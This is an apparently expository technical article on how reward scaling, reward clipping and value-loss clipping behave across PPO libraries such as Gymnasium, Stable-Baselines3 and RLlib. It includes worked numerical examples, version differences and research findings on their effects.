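The wrapper in Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's successor to OpenAI's Gym, has changed between versions, so the same script can scale rewards differently after an upgrade. According to a note in the current code, Gym computed the discounted sum incorrectly from v0.25 onwards, and v0.27 fixed this. The note links to a Gym pull request with the details.

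Someone upgrading at the time could easily have missed the fix, because the Farama Foundation's *v0.27.0 Release Notes* omit it and describe the upgrade from 0.26 as needing little or no effort. The notes also propose version numbers for wrappers, on the grounds that implementation details can change an agent's performance. Results from the affected versions may therefore not be comparable with later ones, even with an identical PPO script.

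The second correction was to the vector wrapper, a separate version of `NormalizeReward` that wraps all parallel copies of the environment at once. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, v1.3.0 (22 April 2026) fixed it "to work identically as the non-vectorized version". But a note in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.vector.stateful_reward* describes a remaining difference that depends on how the copies restart after an episode.

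Gymnasium has three autoreset modes. In next-step mode, a copy of the environment that has finished an episode restarts on the following call to `step`. In same-step mode it restarts within the same call, as vector environments did in Gymnasium v0.x, according to the Farama Foundation's *Deep Dive*. In disabled mode the user has to reset it. Next-step mode became standard in v1.0.0, and v1.1.0 added the other two.

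In next-step mode the vector wrapper ignores the extra restart step and carries the sum over, just as the single-environment wrapper does. In the other two modes it sets the sum to zero when a copy restarts. For the 200-step example, the code gives:

| Wrapper | Long-run σ | Scaled reward for a success |
|---|---|---|
| Stable-Baselines3 `VecNormalize` | 0.050 | 20.0 |
| Gymnasium, single environment | 0.277 | 3.6 |
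| Gymnasium, vector, next-step mode | 0.277 | 3.6 |
| Gymnasium, vector, same-step or disabled mode | 0.050 | 20.0 |

The last row matches Stable-Baselines3 only because the rewards before the last step are all zero. If they weren't, Gymnasium would still drop the old sum on the terminating step, and Stable-Baselines3 would include it.

Changing the autoreset mode can thus multiply the scaled reward by 5.5, even though the setting appears to control only when environments restart. Reproducing a run that uses the vector wrapper requires the Gymnasium version and the autoreset mode as well as the PPO settings.

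### When the wrapper's γ differs from PPO's

The wrapper and PPO should use the same discount factor. The wrapper is meant to give returns and advantages a convenient size, as unixpickle explained in the Lightrun exchange, and PPO computes those with its own γ. But `VecNormalize` and `NormalizeReward` each have a separate `gamma` argument, which defaults to 0.99. If a user sets γ to 0.999 only in PPO, the wrapper stays at 0.99 and the code gives no warning.

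For independent rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the discounted sum has a standard deviation of 1/√(1 − γ²), which is 2.3 at γ = 0.9, 7.1 at 0.99 and 22.4 at 0.999. If PPO uses γ = 0.999 and the wrapper uses 0.99, the scaled returns have a standard deviation of 22.4/7.1 = 3.2 instead of 1. If PPO uses 0.9, their standard deviation is 0.32. The mismatch is larger if rewards have a steady component, because that part of the return is proportional to 1/(1 − γ), which increases tenfold when γ goes from 0.99 to 0.999.

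A mismatch doesn't change which policy is best, since it only multiplies all rewards by a different number. It is mainly a problem in hyperparameter searches. If the search varies PPO's γ and leaves the wrapper's fixed, it also changes the size of the critic's targets. A trial with γ = 0.999 might then do badly because its targets were too large for the learning rate, and the longer horizon would wrongly get the blame. In July 2020, a user asked on the issue tracker of rl-baselines-zoo, a collection of Stable Baselines training scripts, why the training script did not update the γ in `VecNormalize` for each trial.

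The effect of the wrapper's γ also depends on the rule for episode ends. In the 200-step example, Gymnasium's single-environment wrapper turns the reward for a success into 8.9 with γ = 0.9, 3.6 with 0.99 and 2.2 with 0.999. Stable-Baselines3 returns 20.0 in all three cases because its sum never contains more than one reward, which leaves nothing for γ to discount.

A smaller γ shortens the memory of R_t. It doesn't make σ_t react faster to changes in the agent, because the statistics still average R_t over all of training.

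### How σ_t drifts during training

An agent that improves usually collects different rewards, which changes the discounted sums and therefore σ_t. The same raw reward is then scaled to different values early and late in training. Every step since the start of training has equal weight in the running variance, although Stable-Baselines3 describes `VecNormalize` as a "moving average" wrapper, which might suggest that older data gradually counts for less. In the earlier calculation, a sum of 20 raised the variance from 4 to 4.096 after 999 steps. After 999,999 steps, the same sum would raise it only to 4.0001.

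To see what this does, take the 200-step task with Gymnasium's single-environment wrapper. Suppose that the agent succeeds in 5 per cent of episodes for a million steps, and then suddenly learns to succeed every time:

| Steps since the improvement | Successful share of all episodes so far | σ_t | Scaled reward for a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.109 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 14% | 0.174 | 5.8 |
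| 1,000,000 | 53% | 0.279 | 3.6 |
| 9,000,000 | 91% | 0.264 | 3.8 |

In every row, the agent does the same thing in each episode and gets a raw reward of 1. The scaled reward still falls by more than half, then rises slightly, and would slowly approach 4.1 if training continued. It rises because σ_t measures spread, and a mixture of successes and failures produces more varied sums than an unbroken run of successes.

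The critic has to adjust its predictions as the scaled reward changes. In the state just before a success, the correct prediction falls from 9.2 at first to 5.8 after 100,000 steps and 3.6 after a million, although the state, policy and task stay the same. Until the critic's predictions have fallen to match, the computed advantage of a success is too low, as in the earlier example with halved rewards.

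The harm depends on how fast σ_t changes compared with how fast the critic learns. In the example, the first batch of 2,048 steps after the improvement lowers the scaled reward by about 2 per cent, and later batches lower it by less. A critic that trains on each batch ten times can probably keep up with that. The slow averaging prevents a sudden change in the agent from causing an equally sudden change in the targets, but it also leaves the scale out of date for a long time.

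σ_t drifts much faster at the start, when each batch makes up a large share of the data. Gymnasium's documentation for the vector wrapper gives an example in which three copies of MountainCarContinuous run for 100 steps with random actions, first without the wrapper and then with it. Scaling multiplies the mean reward by 4.8 (from −0.034 to −0.160) but the standard deviation by 9.6 (from 0.029 to 0.278). Dividing by a constant would have multiplied both by the same factor, so σ_t must have changed considerably within those 100 steps.

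The Farama Foundation warns that the wrapper won't scale rewards correctly if it is new or if the policy has changed recently. Gymnasium v1.0.0 added a setting, `update_running_mean`, that freezes σ_t when it is False. Its documentation suggests this for evaluation, but a user could also freeze σ_t partway through training to stop the drift. The scale would then reflect only what the agent had done before the freeze. In the example, freezing σ_t just before the improvement would keep every success at 9.2. If the agent had never succeeded before the freeze, all the sums would be zero and almost nothing but ε would be left under the square root, so the first success would be scaled to nearly 10,000.

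## Clipping the scaled reward

After scaling the reward, PPO implementations usually clip it to between −10 and 10. Scaling preserves the ratio between two rewards at a given moment, but clipping can change that ratio, and so can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

The value of 10 is a convention, and GenRL, another reinforcement-learning library, defaults to 20. *Extend and fix reward/return normalizations* (2023), an open issue on Tianshou's tracker, describes a built-in limit of 10 in that library's policy-gradient code as arbitrary. Users can't change the limit and, according to the issue, most probably don't know it exists.

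There is little evidence that the limit helps. An ICLR Blog Track post found no clear sign that clipping after scaling improves learning. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large study of design choices in PPO and related algorithms, tested clipping observations and gradients, but its normalisation and clipping experiments did not cover rewards. Researchers still use the limit; for example, *Hidden States as Value Gradients* clips scaled rewards to ±10.

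### The cut-off in raw units

The limit applies to r/σ_t, so the cut-off for raw rewards is 10σ_t, and it moves whenever σ_t does. Suppose a task has raw rewards of 10 and 50, and σ_t grows from 2 to 10 as the agent improves:

| σ_t | Raw cut-off | Raw 10 becomes | Raw 50 becomes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The larger reward the agent receives is twice the smaller one early in training and five times the smaller one later, even though the environment's rewards haven't changed.

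In tasks that give a varied reward at every step, the limit should rarely matter. If γ = 0.99 and the rewards are independent with a mean of 0, a reward must be 71 standard deviations from zero to reach the limit. Even rewards that alternate between a value and its negative scale to only ±2. The limit mostly affects the first rewards of a run, rare rewards and outliers.

### The first rewards of a run

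With a single environment, the first reward r is also the first discounted sum. Because the starting count is only 0.0001, the update formula gives a variance of about 0.0001(1 + r²), so the scaled reward is

r / σ_1 ≈ 100 r / √(1 + r²)

| First raw reward | Scaled reward | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.95 | 9.95 |
| 1 | 70.7 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 |

Any first reward above about 0.1 hits the limit, because a single number has no spread and the wrapper therefore divides by almost zero. If the first two rewards are both 1, the sums so far are 1 and 1.99, their standard deviation is 0.495, and the second reward scales to about 2.0. A third reward of 1 scales to 1.2.

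Parallel environments keep the first scaled rewards small only if their rewards differ. If eight environments all return 1 on the first step, each reward scales to 200. If four return 1 and four return 0, each reward of 1 scales to 2.0.

The first scaled reward also depends on the library version. In an older version of Stable-Baselines3, resetting the environment added a zero to the reward statistics, so the first reward of 1 was the second number in them and scaled to about 2. The current code, in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_normalize*, no longer adds the zero, so the first reward scales to 70.7.

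lagom leaves the first reward unscaled, because otherwise it would be too large and the limit would simply cut it off. A first reward of 1 therefore stays at 1, although a first reward of 50 still becomes 10.

This workaround doesn't help if the run begins with zeros, as it often does when rewards are rare. If the first non-zero reward arrives on step N, it scales to N/√(N − 1), or roughly √N, whatever its size. The scaled reward is about 22 on step 500 and 100 on step 10,000. If the first non-zero reward arrives on step 99 or later, it always hits the limit in both Stable-Baselines3 and Gymnasium's wrapper.

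An oversized reward on the first step does little damage. GAE passes rewards back to earlier steps, and the first step has none, so only one advantage and one value target are wrong. Clipping still reduces the critic's squared error on that step, from about 5,000 to about 100 if the critic predicts about 0.

### Rare final rewards

The limit can also affect rewards throughout training. Take a task whose only reward, r, comes on the last step of a successful episode, and let p be the share of all steps that give it. In Stable-Baselines3, which sets the discounted sum to zero after each episode, the sum is r on those steps and 0 on all others. In the long run,

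σ = r √(p(1 − p))

and the scaled reward is 1/√(p(1 − p)). The size of r cancels out. The scaled reward reaches 10 when p is about 1/99, so if fewer than about 1 step in 99 gives the reward, the limit always cuts it. Many tasks with a single reward at the end fall below that threshold, since an agent that succeeds every time still does so if its episodes last 100 steps or more.

If every success has the same value and there are no other rewards, this does no harm to the agent's preferences, because replacing 20 with 10 just halves every reward. But suppose that there are two kinds of success, worth 1 and 2, and each occurs on 1 step in 800. The mean of the sums is 3/800 and the mean of their squares is 5/800, so

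σ = √(5/800 − (3/800)²) = 0.0790

| Outcome | Raw reward | Scaled reward | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary success | 1 | 12.7 | 10 |
| Better success | 2 | 25.3 | 10 |

When both rewards are clipped to 10, the agent no longer has a reason to prefer the better outcome, and it has a reason to avoid that outcome if it takes longer. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 2 that arrives 30 steps later has a discounted value of 2 × 0.99³⁰ = 1.48, which is more than an immediate reward of 1. After clipping, the later reward has a discounted value of 7.4 and the immediate one is 10, so the quicker, worse outcome has the higher discounted value.

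The return logged by a `Monitor` would still count the rewards as 1 and 2, so a reader could see from the log that the agent keeps choosing the worse outcome, but not why.

Gymnasium's single-environment wrapper instead carries the final reward into the next episode's sum, which makes σ_t larger. If each episode in the example has 200 steps, the two rewards scale to 2.2 and 4.4, and neither is clipped. With long episodes, γ = 0.99 and the same final reward every time, that reward reaches the limit only if it occurs on fewer than about 1 step in 4,800. If a user moves this task from CleanRL to Stable-Baselines3 and keeps the limit at 10, the agent may therefore no longer receive different rewards for the two outcomes.

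### What the limit protects against

The argument for clipping is that one extreme reward can cause a very large update. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) analysed this problem in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* for networks that learn to predict targets of unknown size. They proved that if the newest target has weight β in the running statistics, its normalised size can't exceed √((1 − β)/β), which is about 100 when β = 0.0001.

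`VecNormalize` gives all past steps equal weight, so β is 1/n after n steps and shrinks throughout training. The same formula bounds a standardised discounted sum at about 1,000 after a million steps. Without a clip, a rare large reward could have a far larger scaled value late in a run than at the start.

Van Hasselt and colleagues also showed the harm in a small experiment. They trained a network to convert binary numbers between 0 and 1,023 to decimal, but every 1,000th example had the target 65,535. With plain gradient descent, the best step size was one tenth of the best step size with normalised targets. The smaller steps limited the damage from the rare example but slowed learning on all the others.

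OpenAI's PPO implementation also shrinks the combined gradient of the policy and the critic whenever its norm exceeds 0.5 (ICLR Blog Track). This keeps an outlier reward from producing an arbitrarily large gradient even if rewards aren't clipped, but the outlier can still leave the rest of the minibatch with little influence on the update. If the critic's gradient has a norm of 50 and the policy's has a norm of 0.3, the code divides both by about 100, which leaves the policy with 0.003. Clipping the reward beforehand reduces this effect.

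Clipping doesn't stop outliers from affecting σ_t, because the wrapper updates its statistics with the raw reward before clipping. Suppose σ_t is 2 after a million steps, and a simulator fault returns a reward of 10,000. The variance rises from 4 to about 104, so σ_t becomes 10.2 and the reward scales to about 980, which the wrapper clips to 10. If the episode continues, the discounted sum stays high for several hundred steps, and σ_t rises to about 71. A normal reward of 4, which used to scale to 2, now scales to 0.06. After nine million more ordinary steps, σ_t is still about 22.

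If faults like this are possible, the raw reward needs its own limit, applied by a wrapper inside the normaliser. This limit is fixed and in the task's own units, so the user can set it just above the largest reward the task can legitimately give.

The ±10 limit also applies only to single steps, so the critic's targets can still be large if many steps in a row give high rewards.

### Keeping only the sign

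OpenAI's Atari wrapper keeps only the sign of each reward. This rule appears in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which tested the deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that predates PPO, on seven Atari games with identical settings. People often trace the rule to a later DQN paper, published by Mnih and colleagues in *Nature* in 2015.

Like reward scaling, the rule lets one learning rate work for games with very different scores. Both papers include the caveat that the rule could affect performance because the agent "cannot differentiate between rewards of different magnitude".

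The rule can reverse a preference between two actions. For example, action A might always give 1 point, while action B gives 10 points half of the time and nothing otherwise.

| Action | Average raw reward | Average after the sign rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0.5 |

B is worth five times as much as A in the game, but an agent trained only on the sign of the reward learns to choose A. Using only the sign can also hide large losses. An action that gives +1 nine times out of ten and −100 otherwise loses 9.1 points on average, but the average of its signs is +0.8.

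Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that an agent trained on clipped rewards maximises how often it scores instead of how much. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, eating a ghost is worth up to 1,600 points, but after clipping it counts the same as eating a pellet. Their agent trained on clipped rewards showed no preference for ghosts, whereas one trained on unclipped rewards learned to hunt them and scored higher.

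The sign rule helped in *Time Pilot*. The agent with full rewards went straight for a mothership, which gave many points and led to the next level. The agent with the sign rule shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that this was partly because both agents used γ = 0.99 and so planned only a dozen or so seconds ahead, a weakness the sign rule made up for.

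*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) describes this loss of information as making rewards partially observable. The agent can't distinguish a reward of 1 from one of 1,000, even if they come from very different situations in the game. OpenAI's Atari code loses more information by summing the rewards over four frames before taking the sign, so two hits within those frames count as one.

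Taking the sign is the same as clipping to ±1 when all rewards are whole numbers, as Atari points are. But a fractional reward, such as an energy penalty of −0.01, is unchanged by clipping to ±1 and becomes −1 under the sign rule. A setting's name may not make clear which rule it applies. A reply in the Ray forum thread *PPO.train incorrect result* explains that `clip_rewards = True` in RLlib replaces each reward with its sign. The setting is one of RLlib's general algorithm options, so it's easy to miss when looking through the PPO options.

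### PPO with and without Atari clipping

Sullivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, ran a large test of whether PPO can do without clipping. They took five techniques from DreamerV3, an algorithm that had performed well on many tasks with a single group of settings, and added them to CleanRL's PPO:

- **Symlog predictions.** The critic learns sign(x) ln(|x| + 1) instead of the return x. This turns 10 into 2.4 and 89 million into 18.3, so large values shrink but keep their order. The code converts the critic's predictions back before using them.
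- **Twohot encoding.** The critic predicts probabilities for 255 fixed values instead of a single number, and its prediction is their average.
- **Critic regularisation.** An extra loss keeps the critic close to a moving average of its own earlier versions.
- **Percentile scaling.** The code divides advantages by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, but only if the gap is above 1.
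- **Unimix.** The agent picks a random action 1 per cent of the time. This applied only to Atari.

The experiments covered 57 Atari games, with three random seeds per game, and 35 simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with five seeds per task. Atari was a hard test of reward scale because maximum scores range from 10 in *Surround* to 89 million in *Video Pinball*. The control tasks all have returns between 0 and 1,000. Sullivan and colleagues ran Atari with and without reward clipping, and tested the techniques all together, one at a time, and with one removed at a time. The work took over 10,000 hours on A100 GPUs, including about 4,000 for development and testing.

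| Change to PPO | Atari with clipping | Atari without clipping | Control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five techniques | About the same | Much better | Worse |
| Symlog alone | Worse | Much better | Worse |

Without reward clipping, the full set of techniques recovered most of the performance of ordinary PPO with clipping, but fell slightly short of it. Symlog contributed the most. When the techniques were removed one at a time, only removing symlog hurt the Atari results. Twohot encoding generally made PPO worse, even when combined with symlog. The other three techniques helped slightly without clipping and hurt slightly with it.

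The results show that Atari clipping is hard to beat for handling very different reward scales. They are weaker evidence about the ±10 limit, because the Atari rule scales and clips in one step and the experiments did not include `VecNormalize`. The comparison may also favour clipping somewhat, because all runs used CleanRL's default learning rate, which matches the one OpenAI used for Atari with the sign rule. The search for better settings covered PPO with the techniques, so plain PPO without clipping might have improved with a different learning rate, although a single rate would still have had to work for all 57 games.

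### Alternatives that keep the size of rewards

Most alternatives to clipping rescale the critic's targets and leave the rewards unchanged. Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Pop-Art, which normalises the targets with a running mean and standard deviation. Whenever these statistics change, Pop-Art also adjusts the critic's last layer so that its predictions in raw units stay the same.

Suppose the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 2 and the critic outputs 3, which represents a raw value of 6. If the standard deviation rises to 4, Pop-Art halves the last layer's weights and bias, so the output becomes 1.5 and still represents 6. `VecNormalize` makes no such correction when σ_t changes, so an output of 3 would represent 12 until the critic relearned the value.

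A version of DQN with Pop-Art and unclipped rewards did at least as well as the version with clipping on 32 of 57 Atari games. The median difference in score, relative to human performance, was 0.4 percentage points in Pop-Art's favour, while the mean difference was 34 points. Scores improved greatly on some games and got much worse on others, as would be expected if clipping changes the task the agent learns. Pop-Art also made gradients more uniform, with typical sizes differing by a factor of less than 100 across 95 per cent of games, compared with almost 10,000 with clipping and more than a million with neither method.

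*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) set a harder problem, in which one agent had to learn all 57 games. The scores are medians across the games, with human performance at 100 per cent:

| Agent | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA, the baseline | Barely 60% | Close to 0% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110% | 101% |

As in the PPO experiments, removing clipping severely reduced the ordinary agent's performance, and a better method recovered most of the lost performance. Clipping still performed slightly better in both studies. It discards information about the size of rewards, but the agent seems to need little of that information on many Atari games.

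Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, object that clipping changes the problem and can make the best behaviour impossible to learn. They divide the temporal-difference error δ_t by a single scale, with

σ² = Var(r) + Var(γ) E(G²)

where G is the discounted return. The discount varies because it counts as 0 on the last step of an episode. On Atari, this brought the critic's losses into a much narrower range than three common alternatives did.

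Their method also handles the first large reward after a long run of zeros. It computes one scale from all past data and another from the current batch, then divides by the larger, so millions of earlier zeros can't make the divisor tiny.

*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces SimbaV2, a network design that scales rewards by running statistics and uses a critic that predicts a distribution over fixed values. Such a critic can't predict anything outside the range of those values. Sullivan and colleagues found that the choice of range strongly affected PPO's performance with twohot encoding.

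### Choosing the limit from the clipped share

A user can check whether the limit matters by counting how many rewards it changes. In Stable-Baselines3, the user can divide `get_original_reward()` by √(`ret_rms.var` + `epsilon`) after every step and count the results outside ±10. In CleanRL, a wrapper between `NormalizeReward` and `TransformReward` can record the scaled rewards before they are clipped. The count should leave out the first few hundred steps, when σ_t is unreliable.

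The share of all steps that reach the limit can be misleading. In the example with final rewards of 1 and 2, it is only 0.25 per cent, but those steps include every reward the agent gets. The share of non-zero rewards that reach the limit is more informative, and in this example it is 100 per cent. It is also useful to measure how much clipping reduces the sum of the absolute scaled rewards. Here, clipping reduces the total for each pair of rewards from 38 to 20, a loss of 47 per cent.

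The right response depends on which rewards exceed the limit:

| Rewards beyond ±10 | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| None after the start of the run | Keep 10 |
| Simulator faults | Keep 10, and also limit the raw reward before scaling |
| Real rewards of one size, with no other rewards | Keep 10, since the order of outcomes doesn't change |
| Real rewards of different sizes, or mixed with smaller costs | Raise the limit or use a fixed scale |

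Clipping can change which behaviour is best because it reduces large rewards but leaves small penalties unchanged. Suppose the reward for success scales to 20 and the small energy penalties along the way add up to 12, so the agent gains 8 by succeeding. If clipping cuts the reward for success to 10, the agent loses 2 by succeeding and does better by doing nothing.

In the example with two kinds of success, a limit of 30 would leave both rewards unclipped, but if the critic predicts 0, its squared error could reach about 900 instead of 100. A fixed scale avoids these larger errors. lagom's `constant_var` setting replaces the running variance with a number chosen by the user. With a variance of 0.25, the rewards of 1 and 2 become 2 and 4, well inside the limit of 10, and the raw cut-off stays at 5 for the whole run.

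Any test of a new limit should compare raw returns over several seeds. Raising the limit can increase the clipped return even if the agent behaves as before.

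## Limits on the value function's training

Many codebases limit how the critic learns from the value targets that GAE computes from the clipped rewards. Two different rules are called value clipping. The rule in OpenAI's Baselines discourages a prediction from moving far within one batch, while RLlib's rule caps the squared error. Both can zero a sample's gradient, but in different situations.

### The Baselines rule

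Let V_old be the critic's prediction from when the agent collected the data, V its current prediction and T the value target. The critic in the 2017 PPO paper minimises (V − T)². The Baselines code, as Engstrom and colleagues set out, instead minimises

max( (V − T)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − T)² )

Take an old prediction of 0, a target of 5 and ε = 0.2:

| New prediction V | Plain squared error | Error with V held within ±0.2 | Gradient |
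|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | Towards the target |
| 0.3 | 22.09 | 23.04 | None |
| −0.3 | 28.09 | 27.04 | Towards the target |
| 9 | 16 | 23.04 | None |
| 10 | 25 | 23.04 | Towards the target |

When V is 0.3, the larger squared error is 23.04, which the code computes from the clipped value 0.2, not V. A small change in V doesn't change this error, so the gradient is zero. If V has moved the wrong way, to −0.3, it still gets a gradient back towards the target. A prediction of 9 overshoots the target by 4, but it gets no gradient from this sample until it passes 9.8 or the next batch brings a new V_old.

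When a user turns on value clipping, Stable-Baselines3 trains only on the error of the clipped prediction, without taking the maximum of the clipped and unclipped errors. The prediction of −0.3 gets no gradient in this version either.

On the first gradient step after data collection, V equals V_old, so value clipping changes nothing. According to the documentation for *ClipPPOLoss* in TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library, clipping has no effect if the current version of the critic produced the stored estimate. A run that takes only one gradient step per batch can therefore have value clipping switched on with no effect.

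### Why large returns slow the critic

If the limit were strict, a prediction could move by at most 0.2 per batch. In the earlier example with rewards of 9 or 11, the first value target was about 866 in raw units. Reaching it from 0 would take 4,330 batches, or 8.9 million steps at 2,048 steps per batch. Reward scaling reduces that target to 3.6, which would take 18 batches to reach.

Reward normalisation and value clipping therefore depend on each other. With σ_t = 241, a clipping limit of 0.2 lets the value prediction move by up to 48 raw points per batch. Removing the reward wrapper but keeping the same clipping limit reduces this to 0.2 raw points.

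A prediction can still move past the limit, because the critic uses the same weights for every state. Suppose a critic has one weight w, starting at 0, and predicts w in state A and 0.1w in state B, with a target of 5 in both. Once w reaches 0.2, state A's prediction has moved by the full limit and state A stops contributing a gradient. State B's prediction is then only 0.02, so its gradient keeps increasing w until w reaches 2. By then the prediction in state A has moved by 2, ten times the limit.

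The optimiser can also move a prediction past the limit. Adam uses a running average of past gradients, so the weights keep moving for a while after the gradient becomes zero, and a single large step can cross the limit before the rule takes effect. Thus 4,330 batches is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

### RLlib's cap on the squared error

RLlib's rule does not use the old prediction. In the older TensorFlow version of the loss, Ray computes (V − T)² for each sample and replaces anything above `vf_clip_param`, 10 by default, with that number:

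min( (V − T)², 10 )

The gradient is zero once the prediction is off by more than √10 ≈ 3.16. If the critic predicts 0 and the target is 100, the squared error of 10,000 is clipped to a loss of 10. Moving the prediction to 1 would lower the squared error to 9,801, but the loss would still be 10, so the critic learns nothing from that sample.

| Old prediction | New prediction | Target | Baselines rule, ε = 0.2 | RLlib's cap of 10 |
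|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | Gradient | No gradient |
| 0 | 0.3 | 2 | No gradient | Gradient |
| 0 | 0.3 | 5 | No gradient | No gradient |

The cap applies from the first gradient step, and a new batch does not reset it. A critic that starts near 0 and is trained only on targets near 100 will stay near 0 for the whole run. If some samples have smaller errors, their gradients may move the shared weights enough to bring the errors on other samples under the cap.

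Reward scaling makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the critic predicts 0, the scaled target of 3.6 gives a squared error of about 13, which is still above the cap. In that example, steps nearer the end of the episode have smaller targets, so the critic would learn from those first.

The policy can still improve when the critic's predictions hardly change. RLlib defaults to λ = 1, so over a complete episode the advantage is the actual discounted return minus the critic's prediction. Good actions therefore still tend to get higher advantages than bad ones, but the critic no longer removes noise from those advantages. The likely symptom is slow or stalled progress rather than no learning.

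Another version of the same RLlib file, *ppo tf policy*, limits how far the prediction moves from the old one, as Baselines does. It also calls the limit `vf_clip_param`, so the name doesn't show which rule a run used. With a limit of 10, a prediction of 0 and a target of 100, this version lets the prediction move by about 10 per batch, whereas the capped version gives it no gradient.

Ray's current PPO configuration still sets `vf_clip_param` to 10. On the newer interface, the configuration uses a PyTorch learner and defines a metric called `vf_loss_unclipped`, which suggests that this learner also caps the loss. A user can check this by comparing the metric with the ordinary value loss. The ordinary loss would be at or below the unclipped one if the learner caps it, since a cap can only lower the loss, and at or above it if the learner uses the Baselines rule, which takes the larger of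 two errors.

### What a capped loss looks like in the log

Suppose 90 per cent of the samples in a batch have a squared error of 10,000 and the rest have an error of 1. With each sample's squared error capped at 10, the loss is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, while the true mean squared error is about 9,000. If the large errors later fell to 100, the logged loss would still be 9.1. A critic that has barely started learning can therefore produce a flat loss curve just under 10, which looks like convergence.

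In the newer interface, `vf_loss_unclipped` should show the real error. The older TensorFlow policy logs the value loss only in capped form, but it also logs the explained variance, which it computes from the predictions and targets without a cap. A critic that predicts nearly the same number everywhere has an explained variance close to 0. A value loss near 10 together with an explained variance near 0 is a strong sign that the cap is too low.

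### A report of PPO failing on a simple task

In the Ray forum thread *Ray RLLIB PPO does not solve very simple problem*, a user of Ray 2.7.1 described an agent that starts at 0 on a line and has to move to a random point between −10 and 10, by up to 1 per step. The reward is minus the distance to the target, and an episode lasts 100 steps. RLlib's PPO never got above a return of about −150, while other PPO libraries quickly reached −60.

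An agent that stood still would score −500 on average, and one that went straight to the target would score about −14. The RLlib agent had therefore learned a good deal before it stopped improving.

A reply suggested raising `vf_clip_param` because a cap of 10 was probably too low for these rewards, and the arithmetic supports this. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays 5 units from the target has a discounted return of about −317 from the first step. If the critic predicts 0, the squared error on that step is about 100,000. Even on the last step, where the return is −5, the squared error is 25. If the agent stays 1 unit away instead, with the same prediction, the squared error is below the cap only on the last three steps of the episode.

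However, nobody in the thread reported testing the suggestion. The user solved the problem by rewarding the change in distance instead of the distance. With that reward, discounted returns stay between about −26 and 26, even if the agent moves as far from the target as the environment allows, so the critic's errors are far smaller. This fits the diagnosis, but the new reward also gives the agent immediate feedback on each move, which would help with any critic.

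The user's code has two other possible causes:

- **Missing time.** The observation does not include the number of steps left. For an agent that stays 5 units away, the correct prediction ranges from −317 to −5 depending on the time, and the critic can't tell which applies.
- **Noisy actions.** The network passes the output that controls the spread of its actions through functions that keep it above 0.31. If RLlib reads this output as the logarithm of the standard deviation, as the variable name `log_std` suggests, the standard deviation is at least 1.37. That is more than the largest allowed move, so the agent could not settle on the target.

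Rerunning the original task with a much higher cap and no other changes would show how much of the gap the cap caused.

### RLlib's warnings

The older interface's warning about the mean reward could not have helped this user, because every reward in the distance task is zero or negative.

The comparison is also unreliable for positive rewards, because it checks a one-step reward against a limit on the squared error in returns. With a steady reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, returns approach 100 and the squared error can reach 10,000, a thousand times the default cap, but no warning appears because the mean reward is only 1. A steady reward would have to exceed 10 per step to trigger the warning, and at that level returns could be near 1,000 and squared errors near a million.

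Ray's code gives a second warning when the policy and critic share layers and the value loss, multiplied by its coefficient, exceeds 100. If the logged loss is the capped one, it can't exceed 10, so with the default coefficient of 1 this warning can never appear.

Both checks are in the function `_training_step_old_api_stack`. Training on the newer interface does not run that function, so users there get neither warning.

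### Evidence on the Baselines rule

Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO on two simulated robots with every combination of value clipping and three other code-level optimizations. They found that reward scaling, the network's initial weights and a falling learning rate each had a significant effect, but did not list value clipping among the optimizations that mattered. An ICLR Blog Track post summarises this as no evidence that value clipping helps, and says its own code includes it only to reproduce earlier results.

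*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* recommends training without value clipping, and gives a stronger reason to leave it out. On five simulated robot tasks, value clipping hurt performance at every limit tested (0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0). The usual limit of 0.2 was not tested, but it lies between 0.1 and 1.0, which both hurt performance.

Large returns may not explain that harm, because the study normalises the critic's targets by default. A limit of 1.0 still made results worse, although it would have let predictions move a whole standard deviation per batch if it applied to the normalised predictions. The researchers suspected that value clipping interacts with value normalisation, and turned clipping off when they tested normalisation.

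Neither study tested RLlib's cap. The closest evidence concerns the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. It limits the gradient from a large error, whereas RLlib's cap removes that gradient altogether. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* found that the Huber loss did worse than the plain squared error on all five tasks, whatever its threshold.

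### Value clipping in language-model training

The Baselines rule has spread to language-model trainers. The PPO loss in torchtune, a library for training language models, applies it with a limit of 0.2 and cites the original lines of Baselines code (PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.rlhf.loss.ppo*). Its separate limit for the probability ratio is 0.1 by default. The clipped fraction it returns covers only the ratio, so measuring how often value clipping applies requires adding a separate count.

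Other work treats the rule as optional. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) calls it a stabilisation detail that many implementations omit. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents the plain squared error as the standard critic loss.

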